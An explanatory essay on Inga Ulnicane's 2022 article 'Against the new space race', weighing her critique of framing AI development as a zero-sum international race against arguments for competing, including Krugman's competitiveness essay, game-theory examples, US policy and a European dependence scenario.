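# Inga Ulnicane's "Against the new space race" and the dispute over calling AI development a race

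## The article and the space race comparison it opposes

In *Against the new space race* (2022), a three-page article in the journal AI & Society, technology policy scholar Inga Ulnicane objects to describing the development of artificial intelligence as a new space race, a rivalry between superpowers in which one country will win the major benefits while the others fall behind. She argues that this description tends to put narrow, short-term economic interests ahead of society's broader and longer-term needs. Her specific complaints are that it makes technology look like a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and gives high technology priority over social problems.

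The journal published the piece as an Open Forum contribution. Ulnicane submitted it in July 2021, the editors accepted it in February 2022, and it went online on 13 March 2022. The print version followed in April 2023 (volume 38, issue 2, pages 681 to 683). ChatGPT came out between the online and print publications, so the text predates much of what readers now associate with AI competition. The European Union funded the work through a grant to the Human Brain Project, a very large European research collaboration. The 18 references include works of economics and innovation policy but also, unusually for a paper on AI policy, a museum's timeline of the space race, official biographies of the rocket engineers Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev, and a news story about Wally Funk, one of the "Mercury 13" women pilots.

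The article is an essay, and the systematic evidence on how governments talk about AI is in longer studies that Ulnicane wrote around the same time. The journal received one of these, *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges* (Ulnicane, 2022), on the day the article went online. That study cites the article for the space race comparison, alongside a 2021 paper by Bryson and Malikova on the idea of an AI cold war.

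### Ulnicane and the study of policy frames

When the article appeared, Ulnicane worked at the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester. She was next at the University of Birmingham, according to an older profile at the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR). The University of Cambridge's page *Dr Inga Ulnicane* lists her current post as assistant professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Before AI, she wrote about European research policy and its slogans, such as "excellent science" and "grand challenges". She also chaired a working group for the Human Brain Project on dual use, meaning the possible misuse or military use of civilian research. Her later work *Governance fix* applies the same method to the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the UK's AI Safety Summit.

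Ulnicane studies policy frames, which are ways of describing a problem that also suggest what should be done about it. She takes the idea from Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who in the 1990s described frames as stories about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed". Framing a problem means selecting some of the messy facts and interests a government faces and giving them order and meaning.

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the others will lose. China's national AI plan of July 2017, for example, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that it also had the aim of "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society." An official in Washington or Brussels who sees the plan as part of a race will focus on the 2030 goal, and the obvious response is to spend more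 and move faster. An official who starts from the other aim would ask whether AI can make society safer and more comfortable, for whom, and whether the same methods would work in their own country.

Ulnicane draws partly on the political scientist Carol Bacchi to explain why the comparison matters so much. Bacchi holds that the framing of a problem affects what people can think about and therefore what they can do. A researcher who takes this seriously looks for what a document omits as well as what it states. Rein and Schön saw frames as competing for resources as well as for meaning, with success in the argument over meaning lending legitimacy to a claim on funds. A ministry or company that persuades parliament that the country is losing a race is much closer to getting its budget.

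*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, draws on research on technological hype. According to this research, high expectations of a new technology hardly ever come true as first imagined, but they still set agendas and attract financing. As more people share them, they become requirements and guidelines. If this is right, the claim that "AI is the next space race" can change what governments do even if it is a poor forecast.

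That 2021 study examines 49 policy documents published from 2016 to 2018 by national governments, international organizations, consultancies, think tanks and civil society groups. Close reading can establish which frames officials and lobbyists use, but it cannot on its own establish that a frame led to a particular budget or defeated a particular regulation. The sample also leaves out China, the other supposed competitor in the race, because the team, for practical reasons, used only documents available in English from the European Union, the United States and international bodies from those regions.

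### From Sputnik to "AI superpowers"

The original space race was the Cold War contest between the United States and the Soviet Union for dominance in space. The Soviet Union began it in October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and in 1961 put the first human into orbit. Both governments wanted to show the world that their political system produced better science, and they knew that a rocket able to lift a satellite could also carry a warhead. Alarmed by Sputnik, the United States spent heavily on technology and created a space agency, NASA, which landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. By then both countries had signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

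Commentators began comparing AI development to the space race in 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the Chinese plan of that July, which US technology and defense circles noticed at once. One early reaction was a sponsored article in The Atlantic by Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS. It placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. As a defense contractor, Booz Allen had an obvious interest in that conclusion. In September Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI would lead the world, and in November John Allen and Amir Husain published an essay calling AI the next space race.

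In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had earlier run Google's operations in China, published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*. Ulnicane cites the book for the view that rivalry between the United States and China largely drives the development of AI. Lee also used the Sputnik comparison, but from the Chinese side. He saw China's Sputnik moment in the success of AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, against the best human players of Go. Each country could thus see itself as the one startled by the other. In the United States the comparison was still in use in July 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of the Moon landing. ZNetwork's *Why an AI Race Between the U.S. and China Is a Terrible, Terrible Idea* quotes, with some scorn, the phrase "whether another Sputnik moment is around the corner" from an article published that month.

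The language caught on quickly because, Ulnicane argues, governments had been talking this way for decades. During the twentieth century, people in Britain thought Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan were technologically superior. The United States worried about Japan in the 1980s. The European Union built up its technology policy largely out of concern about a gap with the United States, then with Japan, and recently with China. Ulnicane traces both these worries and the talk of an AI race to what she calls the economic competitiveness frame, the view that technology policy exists to make the nation richer and keep it ahead of others.

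### Space race, arms race, cold war

Writers on AI use three historical comparisons, often in the same paragraph, but the comparisons imply different prizes and dangers.

The space race framing stresses prestige and technological leadership. The prize is being seen to come first, and the danger is humiliation and dependence on somebody else's technology. The framing also suggests a finish line, which is the part that fits AI least well. The Moon landing happened on a particular day, but AI spreads through hospitals, offices and armies at different speeds. That makes it much harder to say what would count as winning, unless one picks a single milestone such as a machine that matches people at everything. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the original contest mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace, while people expect AI to affect every sector of the economy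 and society.

The arms race framing compares AI development to rival states building up weapons. The prize is military power, the danger is war, and there is no finish line because each side keeps responding to what the other does. This is clearest with autonomous weapons. *Global, selective, or both* explains that when a single country begins building weapons run by AI, all the others have a reason to build them too. The US National Security Commission on AI reasoned this way when it argued that the United States could not give up such weapons alone while its enemies kept them. *AI Technologies and International Relations* notes that the framing also favors powerful states, especially the great powers, as the main actors, and that critics think it hides what countries could achieve by working together.

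The cold war comparison is wider and vaguer than the space race one. Ulnicane (2024), in *The politics of purpose*, a chapter in a European Trade Union Institute book, describes it as a rivalry between two superpowers that represent different political and economic systems. In this rivalry, they compete for influence over the rules and values by which other countries will use AI. The danger is a lasting split of the world into two blocs, with export controls, sanctions and investment limits between them, and pressure on everyone else to choose a side.

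Real statements do not always fit neatly into one comparison. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* treats Putin's remark as typical of arms race rhetoric, while Ulnicane groups it in the chapter with declarations of global leadership and finds a "neo-imperialist undertone" in it. The choice of comparison still matters in practice because each suggests a different remedy. Fear of losing a space race is an argument for research funding. Fear of an arms race can justify more weapons, but it is also the classic argument for arms control. Comparison to a cold war makes trade policy relevant.

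Some people who dislike race talk as much as Ulnicane does still defend the space race comparison. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, told Computer Weekly (*Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*) that describing AI as a zero-sum arms race between the United States and China is "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She wants policymakers to think of the space race instead, because she thinks it shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a framework of rules. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that she exaggerates when she likens AI to mid-century space as a "blank sheet for global norms", since neither field was ever really blank. Harding draws on the agreements between the space race rivals, while Ulnicane focuses on their contest to be first.

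### Zero-sum and positive-sum games

Both Harding and Ulnicane use the term "zero-sum", which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, one side's gains equal the other side's losses, so together they add up to zero. If two people divide a cake, a bigger slice for one means a smaller slice for the other. In a positive-sum game, all sides can gain, though not necessarily equally. Two neighbors who lend each other tools both benefit, even if one has better tools.

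Ulnicane's 2024 chapter contrasts two views of what technology policy is for. The economic competitiveness frame treats technology development around the world as zero-sum. What she calls the societal challenges frame holds that technology policy should help with problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. It treats technology development as positive-sum, since many countries can benefit from the same advance. To criticize zero-sum thinking, she relies on the economist Paul Krugman, who in 1994 called national competitiveness a "dangerous obsession" and argued that countries do not compete the way corporations do. A company can lose its customers to a rival with a better product, but a country can benefit from technological advances made elsewhere.

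The three comparisons fit these terms less neatly than the debate suggests. Being first on the Moon was zero-sum, because only one country could do it. But the same rocket programs also produced satellites, and people in countries that never built a rocket could use the weather forecasts. An arms race is not strictly zero-sum. *Global, selective, or both* classes it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two states that match each other weapon for weapon can end up with the same balance of power they started with, but with less money and more risk.

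## Ulnicane's case against the race and for cooperation

### Why countries do not compete like companies

Ulnicane's case against zero-sum thinking rests on an essay about trade, Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994). In June 1993 Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, told European leaders that unemployment was high because Europe could not compete with the United States and Japan, and he proposed investing in infrastructure and high technology. Krugman called this an evasion. Most economists who studied Europe blamed taxes, regulations and welfare benefits that discouraged hiring and job-seeking, an explanation that was much harder to give to political leaders.

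Krugman's main point is that a country is not a big company. Countries do not go out of business, as companies do when they cannot pay their workers and suppliers. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals. Pepsi's workers buy hardly any of Coca-Cola's output, so one company tends to succeed at the other's expense. The United States and Europe also sell competing products, but they are among each other's main customers and suppliers. If Europe does well, Americans get a richer export market and better or cheaper imports.

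He also checked the competitive view against American statistics. If foreign rivals were making Americans poorer, Americans would have had to sell their exports ever more cheaply, and their purchasing power would have grown more slowly than their output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour worked grew by 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, output per hour grew by 0.73 percent a year and purchasing power by 0.65 percent. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth.

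Krugman had many critics. ITIF (2011), a Washington technology policy think tank, considered his view a comfortable excuse for losing. It cited its own ranking of 40 countries and regions, in which the United States came last for improvement in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. But the ranking shows only that others improved faster, and Krugman claimed that their improvement did not make Americans poorer. The economist Lester Thurow titled his reply, which appears in the 1994 reader *Competitiveness*, "Microchips, not potato chips". This points to a harder problem for anyone who applies Krugman's argument to AI, because what a country makes may matter, particularly if everyone needs it and few can supply it.

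Ulnicane needs only a modest version of Krugman's argument, since she writes that international development is "not necessarily" zero-sum. An example with invented numbers shows how far that version supports her case. Suppose an AI tool that finds cancers early on medical scans costs $40 million to develop. It is worth $100 million to country A's hospitals and $70 million to country B's. Country A develops it first and can sell B a license for $20 million.

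| What happens (in $ millions) | A's gain | B's gain | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells B a license | 80 | 50 | 130 | 30 |
| A keeps the tool to itself | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Each country builds its own | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Both countries do best when A sells the tool. An official who judges success by the size of A's lead would rather keep it at home, which leaves A $20 million poorer and B's patients without the tool.

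The license fee itself is zero-sum, however, because every extra dollar B pays goes to A. If B can build the tool, it will refuse to pay more than $40 million. If it can't, A could charge $65 million and leave B with a gain of only $5 million. So a country has reason to want some AI expertise of its own even when everyone gains from trade, but this doesn't give it a reason to be first. Krugman also accepted that countries compete for status and power, and his figures on living standards don't measure military strength.

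### How a race makes rules look like a handicap

The complaint about regulation also depends on the idea of a race. If one country must win, a law that makes developers test a medical tool before selling it seems to hold back only that country's own developers. The official who proposes the law has to show both that it protects patients and that the delay won't make the country fall behind. A company that dislikes the law can oppose it more easily, because it only has to argue that testing will give a foreign rival the lead, not that testing is useless.

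Ulnicane develops the point in her chapter in *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024), edited by Ponce Del Castillo. She writes that interest groups can use talk of competitiveness to lobby for more funding or favorable policies, and she asks whether the race has become a convenient argument for weaker rules in the European Union. She also thinks that rankings of countries' AI performance reinforce the sense of a race.

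Some evidence for this comes from *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021), which compared how policy documents treat ethics and law. Governments and other organizations were enthusiastic about ethics codes. When they discussed regulation, they usually warned that too much of it would hamper innovation or drive it to other jurisdictions, and that nobody could define AI precisely or predict what it would do. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that the doubts about definition and prediction might apply to ethics codes too, but were rarely raised about them. By 2019 other researchers could review 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, while there were few binding rules.

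This is consistent with Ulnicane's mechanism but doesn't prove it, since legislators may also hold off on regulation because the technology is hard to define. The later record on deregulation is a better test of whether fear of foreign rivals changes laws. In 2018 the European Commission took the opposite position, presenting a solid ethical and legal framework as Europe's distinctive strength in the global competition. The Commission still accepted the idea of a race and disagreed only about whom regulation would help.

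### The Moon and the ghetto

Ulnicane also objects that the space race framing puts high technology before social problems. She cites *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), in which the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools in its poor city neighborhoods.

A race favors projects that rivals can see. A government can impress them with a Moon landing or the most powerful AI model, but not with a fall in the number of children leaving school early. Krugman gives another example of this bias. In the early 1990s, US guidelines for research funding stressed international competitiveness. This favored inventions for manufacturers, which generally compete abroad, over inventions for service firms, which generally do not. Yet he considered slow productivity growth in services the most important cause of stagnating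 American living standards.

Nelson's answer only partly supports Ulnicane. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (2021), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes the book as attributing an important part of the difference to know-how. Engineers could reach the Moon by improving technology that already existed, most people involved agreed on the goal, and everyone could see whether a rocket worked. With urban poverty, people disagreed about what the problem was and what would count as solving it. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson found the same unevenness decades later, with great advances against many diseases but little progress in how schools educate children.

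If Nelson is right, a government cannot fix its schools just by moving money out of the AI budget. It would also have to find out what works. His argument is stronger against the hope that winning a technological race will also solve social problems. Ulnicane also cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who wants governments to tackle today's social problems with the determination of the Moon program. The reviewer is sympathetic but thinks Mazzucato never explains how that could work when, unlike with the Moon program, people do not agree on the goal.

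### What 49 policy documents show

In her longer 2022 study, Ulnicane re-examined the 49 policy documents that she and her colleagues had collected for their earlier work, this time looking at the stated purpose of developing AI. She looked for the economic competitiveness and societal challenges frames, and found many examples of both.

The promised economic gains were large. One White House report raised the possibility that AI could double annual growth by 2035 in the countries analyzed, and a British parliamentary group cited an estimate of £140 billion for the UK economy by 2034. These promises came with a fear of falling behind. The European Commission warned in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train", and that without more effort Europe would lose skilled people and end up consuming solutions developed elsewhere. The proposed remedies were familiar, such as research money,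 skilled workers and tax reform. Regulation mostly appeared as a burden, as in a House of Lords report that included the claim that it could make British industry less innovative and less competitive.

The social promises were just as confident. The Commission said AI was helping to treat chronic diseases, reduce traffic deaths and fight climate change. In a report, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, said it expected AI to be central to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets that includes ending poverty and hunger. Ulnicane objects that such statements treat AI as a technological fix, a technical solution to problems that also need political and social change. In Britain the two purposes had practically merged. The government's industrial strategy listed AI among four "grand challenges", which the government described as fields where the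 UK could lead the world.

Ulnicane set out to study a controversy between the two frames but found no open one. Officials listed growth and social benefit together and hardly discussed whether they could conflict. They did not ask, for example, whether a focus on growth would mean neglecting social problems, or what a government would have to give up to pursue both. Ulnicane counts this lack of discussion among her main findings, and it suggests that governments were avoiding a difficult choice. But it also makes the article's claim about priorities harder to support, because the documents still included social aims, and one cannot tell from the texts alone which aim governments put first when money was short.

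The study has other limits. Like earlier work on these documents by Ulnicane's team, it leaves out China and cannot link a frame to any budget or law, though she recommends studying that link in future research. The documents end four years before ChatGPT's release. Ulnicane gives examples of each frame but does not count how many of the 49 documents use it, so a reader cannot judge how often competitiveness comes first. National security is not one of the two frames she chose in advance, although many people who want to win an AI race care about it most.

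### Europe's mixed messages

The two frames differ in their views of technology's effects as well as in their goals. In a table in her 2024 chapter, Ulnicane notes that in the economic competitiveness frame these effects are always good, while in the societal challenges frame they can be good or bad. This difference helps explain the argument about regulation. Someone who thinks technology is always good will want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible, and will see a rule mainly as a delay. Someone who expects harm as well as benefit may think the same rule helps make the technology worth having.

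The European Union has tried to hold both views. Ulnicane finds that EU policymakers have said at various times that they are behind in a fierce global competition, that they want to lead in their own way and by their own values, and that they have no interest in winning or losing a race. The EU already had an ambition to lead at the start of this century, when the Lisbon Strategy was supposed to make it the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy. The strategy had limited success. In 2021 the Commission was again hoping to promote European values worldwide through "global competitiveness and leadership".

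Ulnicane finds this quite similar to American policy. A 2019 executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI also linked leadership to national values, and it aimed to open foreign markets to American AI companies while protecting American technology from "strategic competitors". The EU's talk of trustworthy AI may still lead to different products and laws. But a government that wants everyone else to adopt its values and buy its technology is still competing, even if its reason for doing so is more attractive.

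Ulnicane then asks whether global leadership is worth the money, whether society needs it, and whose interests the race serves. She clearly suspects that it often serves companies, but the seven-page chapter offers no data on lobbying or on who receives public money for AI. The closest thing to evidence is in the 2021 paper, where Ulnicane and colleagues quote an EU advisory body's view that five big technology companies control the vast majority of AI development. That shows which companies could benefit from race talk, but not that they are responsible for it.

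### Cooperation directed at social goals

Ulnicane proposes that governments instead start with a social problem and ask how technology can help solve it. Disease and climate change cross borders, and no single profession fully understands either. She therefore wants scientists, companies, civil society groups and governments to work on such problems together, internationally where necessary.

Ulnicane and colleagues add some detail with six lessons from research on earlier emerging technologies. One is that the state can do much more than correct market failures. It can reduce the harm new technology causes, help the public take part in decisions and mediate between groups that want different things. Another comes from Responsible Innovation, an approach that researchers have applied to nanotechnology and synthetic biology, mainly in Europe. Its supporters ask developers to anticipate the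 effects of their work, involve outsiders, question their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. The response may be a new regulation, a funding program or even a moratorium. People who believe a rival is close behind will find it hard to consider a moratorium.

They conclude that countries should build on international research collaboration, supported by science diplomacy, in which science officials and foreign ministries work together on shared problems. Some of this was already happening when they wrote, as governments that described each other as competitors studied and borrowed from each other's AI strategies. However, distance and cultural differences make joint research slow and expensive to coordinate.

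Ulnicane and colleagues give little detail about institutions. Their 2021 paper mentions two models that others had suggested for AI. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and the other is CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share very expensive machines. They ask whether AI needs a large laboratory on one site or whether a network would suit it better, but they do not choose. They argue that concrete recommendations have to fit local circumstances and that no single design would work everywhere. That is reasonable for a hospital project but less satisfactory for an agreement between great powers, which would need rules on membership and money, and a way to deal with a country that breaks its promises. They also do not explain why a government that believes it is winning would join, which is a difficulty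 for any US-China talks.

Ulnicane acknowledges weaknesses in the societal challenges frame. In her 2024 chapter, she criticizes officials who praise AI as a way to promote gender balance and fight climate change, when AI has often reinforced gender and racial bias and does considerable environmental harm. She warns that exaggerated promises could lead to a backlash. Even a well-designed program may fail, because nobody can fully steer the development of a technology and the problems are complex. In her 2022 study, she also acknowledges disagreement about the right scale. Some researchers want global collaboration, while others think the challenges vary so much from place to place that local projects are better.

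Ulnicane and colleagues warn that business interests can capture forums meant for public participation, and they report that early experience with AI forums suggested this. They draw on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than the broad public. This is her most troubling reservation, and it is a problem for her whole argument, because the companies that can exploit the fear of losing a race can also dominate a consultation on AI for social good. Replacing the race frame with a social-good frame would therefore not by itself change who gets their way.

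In her 2025 article *Governance fix*, Ulnicane finds real collaboration in international initiatives such as the AI Safety Summit and a process begun by the G7 group of rich democracies, but a small number of developed countries dominate it. The discussion is mostly about managing risks, with little about what the technology is for, and the public has only a limited role. She calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix", and she wants governments to use their power to bring many more people into the decisions. In 2022 she had objected that the race stood in the way of cooperation. By 2025 she had found that governments could cooperate and still neglect the question of what AI is for.

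## The case for competing to lead in AI

Ulnicane's example of the space race framing is John Allen and Amir Husain's *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2017 essay in the magazine Foreign Policy. It opens with a Cold War warning from Lyndon Johnson, then US Senate majority leader, that whoever won the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". Allen and Husain admit that Johnson, and later Putin, may have exaggerated, but they think both men understood how much technology adds to a country's power. Allen and Husain feared that the United States was about to lose the AI race.

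Allen had commanded the international force in Afghanistan. According to Gulf News, which reprinted the essay, he sat on the board of SparkCognition, an AI company that Husain founded and ran. The two men asked for tax breaks for AI start-ups, so they had a stake in the argument. Their other proposals are harder to attribute to self-interest. They wanted more green cards for AI experts and more federal grants for laboratories at public universities. They also opposed export curbs, because earlier American limits on encryption and basic processors had only created a market for foreign suppliers.

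### What the White House wants to win

By July 2025 the White House had adopted the space race comparison. The full title of its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins "Winning the Race", and the introduction calls on the United States and its allies to win this race as America won the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", which runs from chips and models to the applications people use, will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump making a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

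In the plan's opening quotation, Trump speaks of achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Because dominance has to be maintained, this goal has no finish line. Nobody has to say when the AI race would be won, but the effort also has to continue indefinitely.

To speed up innovation, the White House wants to remove rules that it thinks slow developers down, encourage models that anyone can download and modify, and build automated laboratories for science. To provide infrastructure, it wants to exempt many data center projects from environmental review, open federal land to them and expand the power grid. Abroad, it wants to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It proposes checking the location of exported chips, controlling more of the parts that go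 into chipmaking machines, and using tariffs against allies who supply what America withholds. Allen and Husain also see a race, but they had warned that export curbs help rivals.

### A lasting military advantage

The most ambitious argument for racing concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) present the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* in order to attack it. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". They also quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". According to this argument, if a rival could gain such an advantage, the United States has to gain it first.

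*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a small lead might become permanent. AI systems take over AI research, so the leading country improves faster and the gap widens. It then uses its lead to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back. Eventually nobody can catch up. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely.

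Several conditions must hold for the leader to succeed. Katzke and Futerman argue that the jump in military capability would have to be very sudden, because otherwise rivals could keep up through their own projects. The new capability would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a government would need great confidence in its cyberweapons before risking its cities on them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that an AI able to overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly behind.

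Falling behind in AI could hurt a country even if nobody gains permanent dominance. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) considers two possibilities. If private companies drive development, military uses may spread quickly and being first may bring little advantage. If commercial AI is hard to adapt for war, the countries that manage it first will gain more, and those that fail to adapt will lose more. A government that cannot tell which possibility it faces has a good reason to keep up, but a weaker reason to insist on being first.

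### Standards, values and the Sputnik effect

The White House also expects the country that leads in AI to write the rules. A health ministry that builds its systems on American models and chips will train its staff on them, and switching later will be expensive. The White House argues that if American companies do not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will buy from America's rivals and come to depend on them. It complains that Chinese companies have already tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which can affect what cameras do in many countries.

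It is less clear that American values would spread with American technology, or which values those would be. The plan calls for evaluating Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also directs the US standards agency to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks. The values a foreign buyer gets could change with an American election. Many buyers would still prefer that to Chinese censorship, which is a fair argument for having an American option, but not for making it the only one.

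Allen and Husain make a different argument, about the domestic effects of a race. They credit Kennedy's promise to go to the Moon with drawing young Americans into mathematics, computing and engineering, though they give no figures. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls for "a surge of focus and funding" like the one that followed Sputnik.

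Ulnicane would agree that talk of a race can influence spending, which is much of why she worries about it. She disputes where the money goes. Fear of a rival makes spending urgent but doesn't help a government decide what to buy. The need has also changed since 2017, when Allen and Husain protested proposed cuts to research agencies. American companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so a new Sputnik moment would be most useful if it funded things they have little reason to pay for, such as basic research and teaching.

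### Holding back alone

Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes the remark but, as its title suggests, takes a different view. Apart from the talk of slavery, Vance's point is serious, because a country that holds back alone may give up influence without preventing the danger it fears.

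An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Countries A and B each decide whether to race ahead with a powerful but poorly tested kind of AI or hold it back. They compete for 10 points of influence. If they make the same choice, they get 5 points each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. These systems also cause accidents that cross borders, so each country loses 3 points if one or both race.

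| A's choice | B's choice | A's result | B's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Race | Hold back | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Hold back | Race | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 points by racing and only 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 points by racing and loses 2 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Vance worries about the third row, where A's restraint leaves it with 4 fewer points of influence than racing would and prevents no accidents.

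This game is positive-sum because both countries gain if they hold back together, raising the total from 4 points to 10. Cooperation still fails, however, so even if Ulnicane is right that AI is not a zero-sum game, it doesn't follow that countries will cooperate. She would also need a way to change the rewards. If an agreement took 2 points from a country that cheated, for instance, racing alone would earn 4 points instead of 6, which is less than either country gets from mutual restraint. But someone would have to detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

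The result also depends on how bad the accidents are. If they take 5 points from each country instead of 3, a country that races alone gets only 4 points, so neither wants to break a shared restraint. Each would still race if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and they think a race to superintelligence would be one. Vance's argument is also weaker if B is racing mainly because it fears A, since restraint by A might then make both countries safer.

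### Where Krugman's argument stops

The 10 points of influence in the example are zero-sum, and Krugman's essay doesn't change that, because he wrote about trade and living standards, where a neighbor's success usually helps. Security often depends on how strong a country is compared with its rivals. Katzke and Futerman write, "Advantage is necessarily relative." This is the main objection to Ulnicane's use of Krugman, who himself accepted that countries compete for power.

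In the earlier example of a tool that finds cancers, an official who kept it at home to protect country A's lead made both countries worse off. Now suppose the tool finds submarines that carry nuclear missiles. These submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find and destroy. If A sells B the tool, A earns a license fee and B learns where A's submarines are. The official now has a good reason to keep the tool at home. Even if A has the tool too, both countries may be less safe than before it existed.

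Ulnicane could reply that much AI policy has nothing to do with military power. The documents she studied promised economic growth and better treatment for chronic diseases. Even the Action Plan has a long passage on retraining workers, and it describes health care as especially slow to adopt AI. US security is not weakened when a Chinese hospital uses AI to read scans more accurately, or when an American rule requires medical software to be tested.

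That works well for particular uses of AI, but less well for the general-purpose models behind them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI "the quintessential dual-use technology", because the same methods serve civilian and military purposes. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), ordered officials to arrange for the armed forces to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

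If the department meets that target, a lead in office software could become a military lead within a month. The same chips can run AI for a hospital or an army. Ulnicane's reply therefore works as a defence of rules on how hospitals, schools and employers use AI, but it does not settle who should be able to build the largest models or buy the most advanced chips. These two questions were easier to separate when she wrote her article, before ChatGPT was released.

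### *Europe 2031* and the fear of dependence

For Europeans, the argument for competing is more about independence than global dominance. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that eight researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June 2026, follows a European Commission official as Europe falls behind. At the start, Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI and the United States has 80 percent. In 2029 the United States begins rationing access to the best models and halves the computing power that most of Europe can get from American cloud companies. In 2031 it demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of machines essential for producing advanced chips. Europe's options are then to become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

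Maximilian Negele, a co-author, explained the reasoning in a podcast debate that Jahangir (2026) published as *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*. He distinguishes competitiveness, which is how much value a region creates, from sovereignty, which he sums up as "can somebody else pull the rug from under you?" This worry does not depend on zero-sum thinking, because Europe and the United States can both gain from trade in AI even if only one of them can cut the other off. In the cancer example, a country that could not build the tool had to pay more for a license, and the seller could also refuse to sell.

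Two days after the scenario was published, the US government told Anthropic to block foreigners from its latest Fable model, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. In the scenario, nothing like this happens until 2029. Negele thinks the order came partly from a quarrel between the government and the company, and partly from real security concerns. The order does not make the rest of the timeline likely, but it shows that Washington is willing to restrict access.

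The authors want Europe to build far more data centers, if necessary with American companies, so that it has something to bargain with. One of them told Schaefer that in a crisis Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centers on its soil. They also recommend an alliance with countries such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and more investment in robotics. Frederike Kaltheuner, Negele's opponent in the debate, calculated that the plan's computing target for 2031 would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024.

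In *Running the Wrong Race*, Orlowski, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore's AI institute, agrees that dependence is dangerous and that the EU is bad at turning announcements into action. But he thinks the authors have accepted Silicon Valley's idea of what the race is. AI includes robots, scientific tools and public services as well as large general models, so he sees several contests, with Europe behind in only some of them. He wants Europe to concentrate on products that others need and cannot easily replace, with different countries leading in different fields. His partial model is the European Space Agency, whose members share some commitments and choose which other programs to fund.

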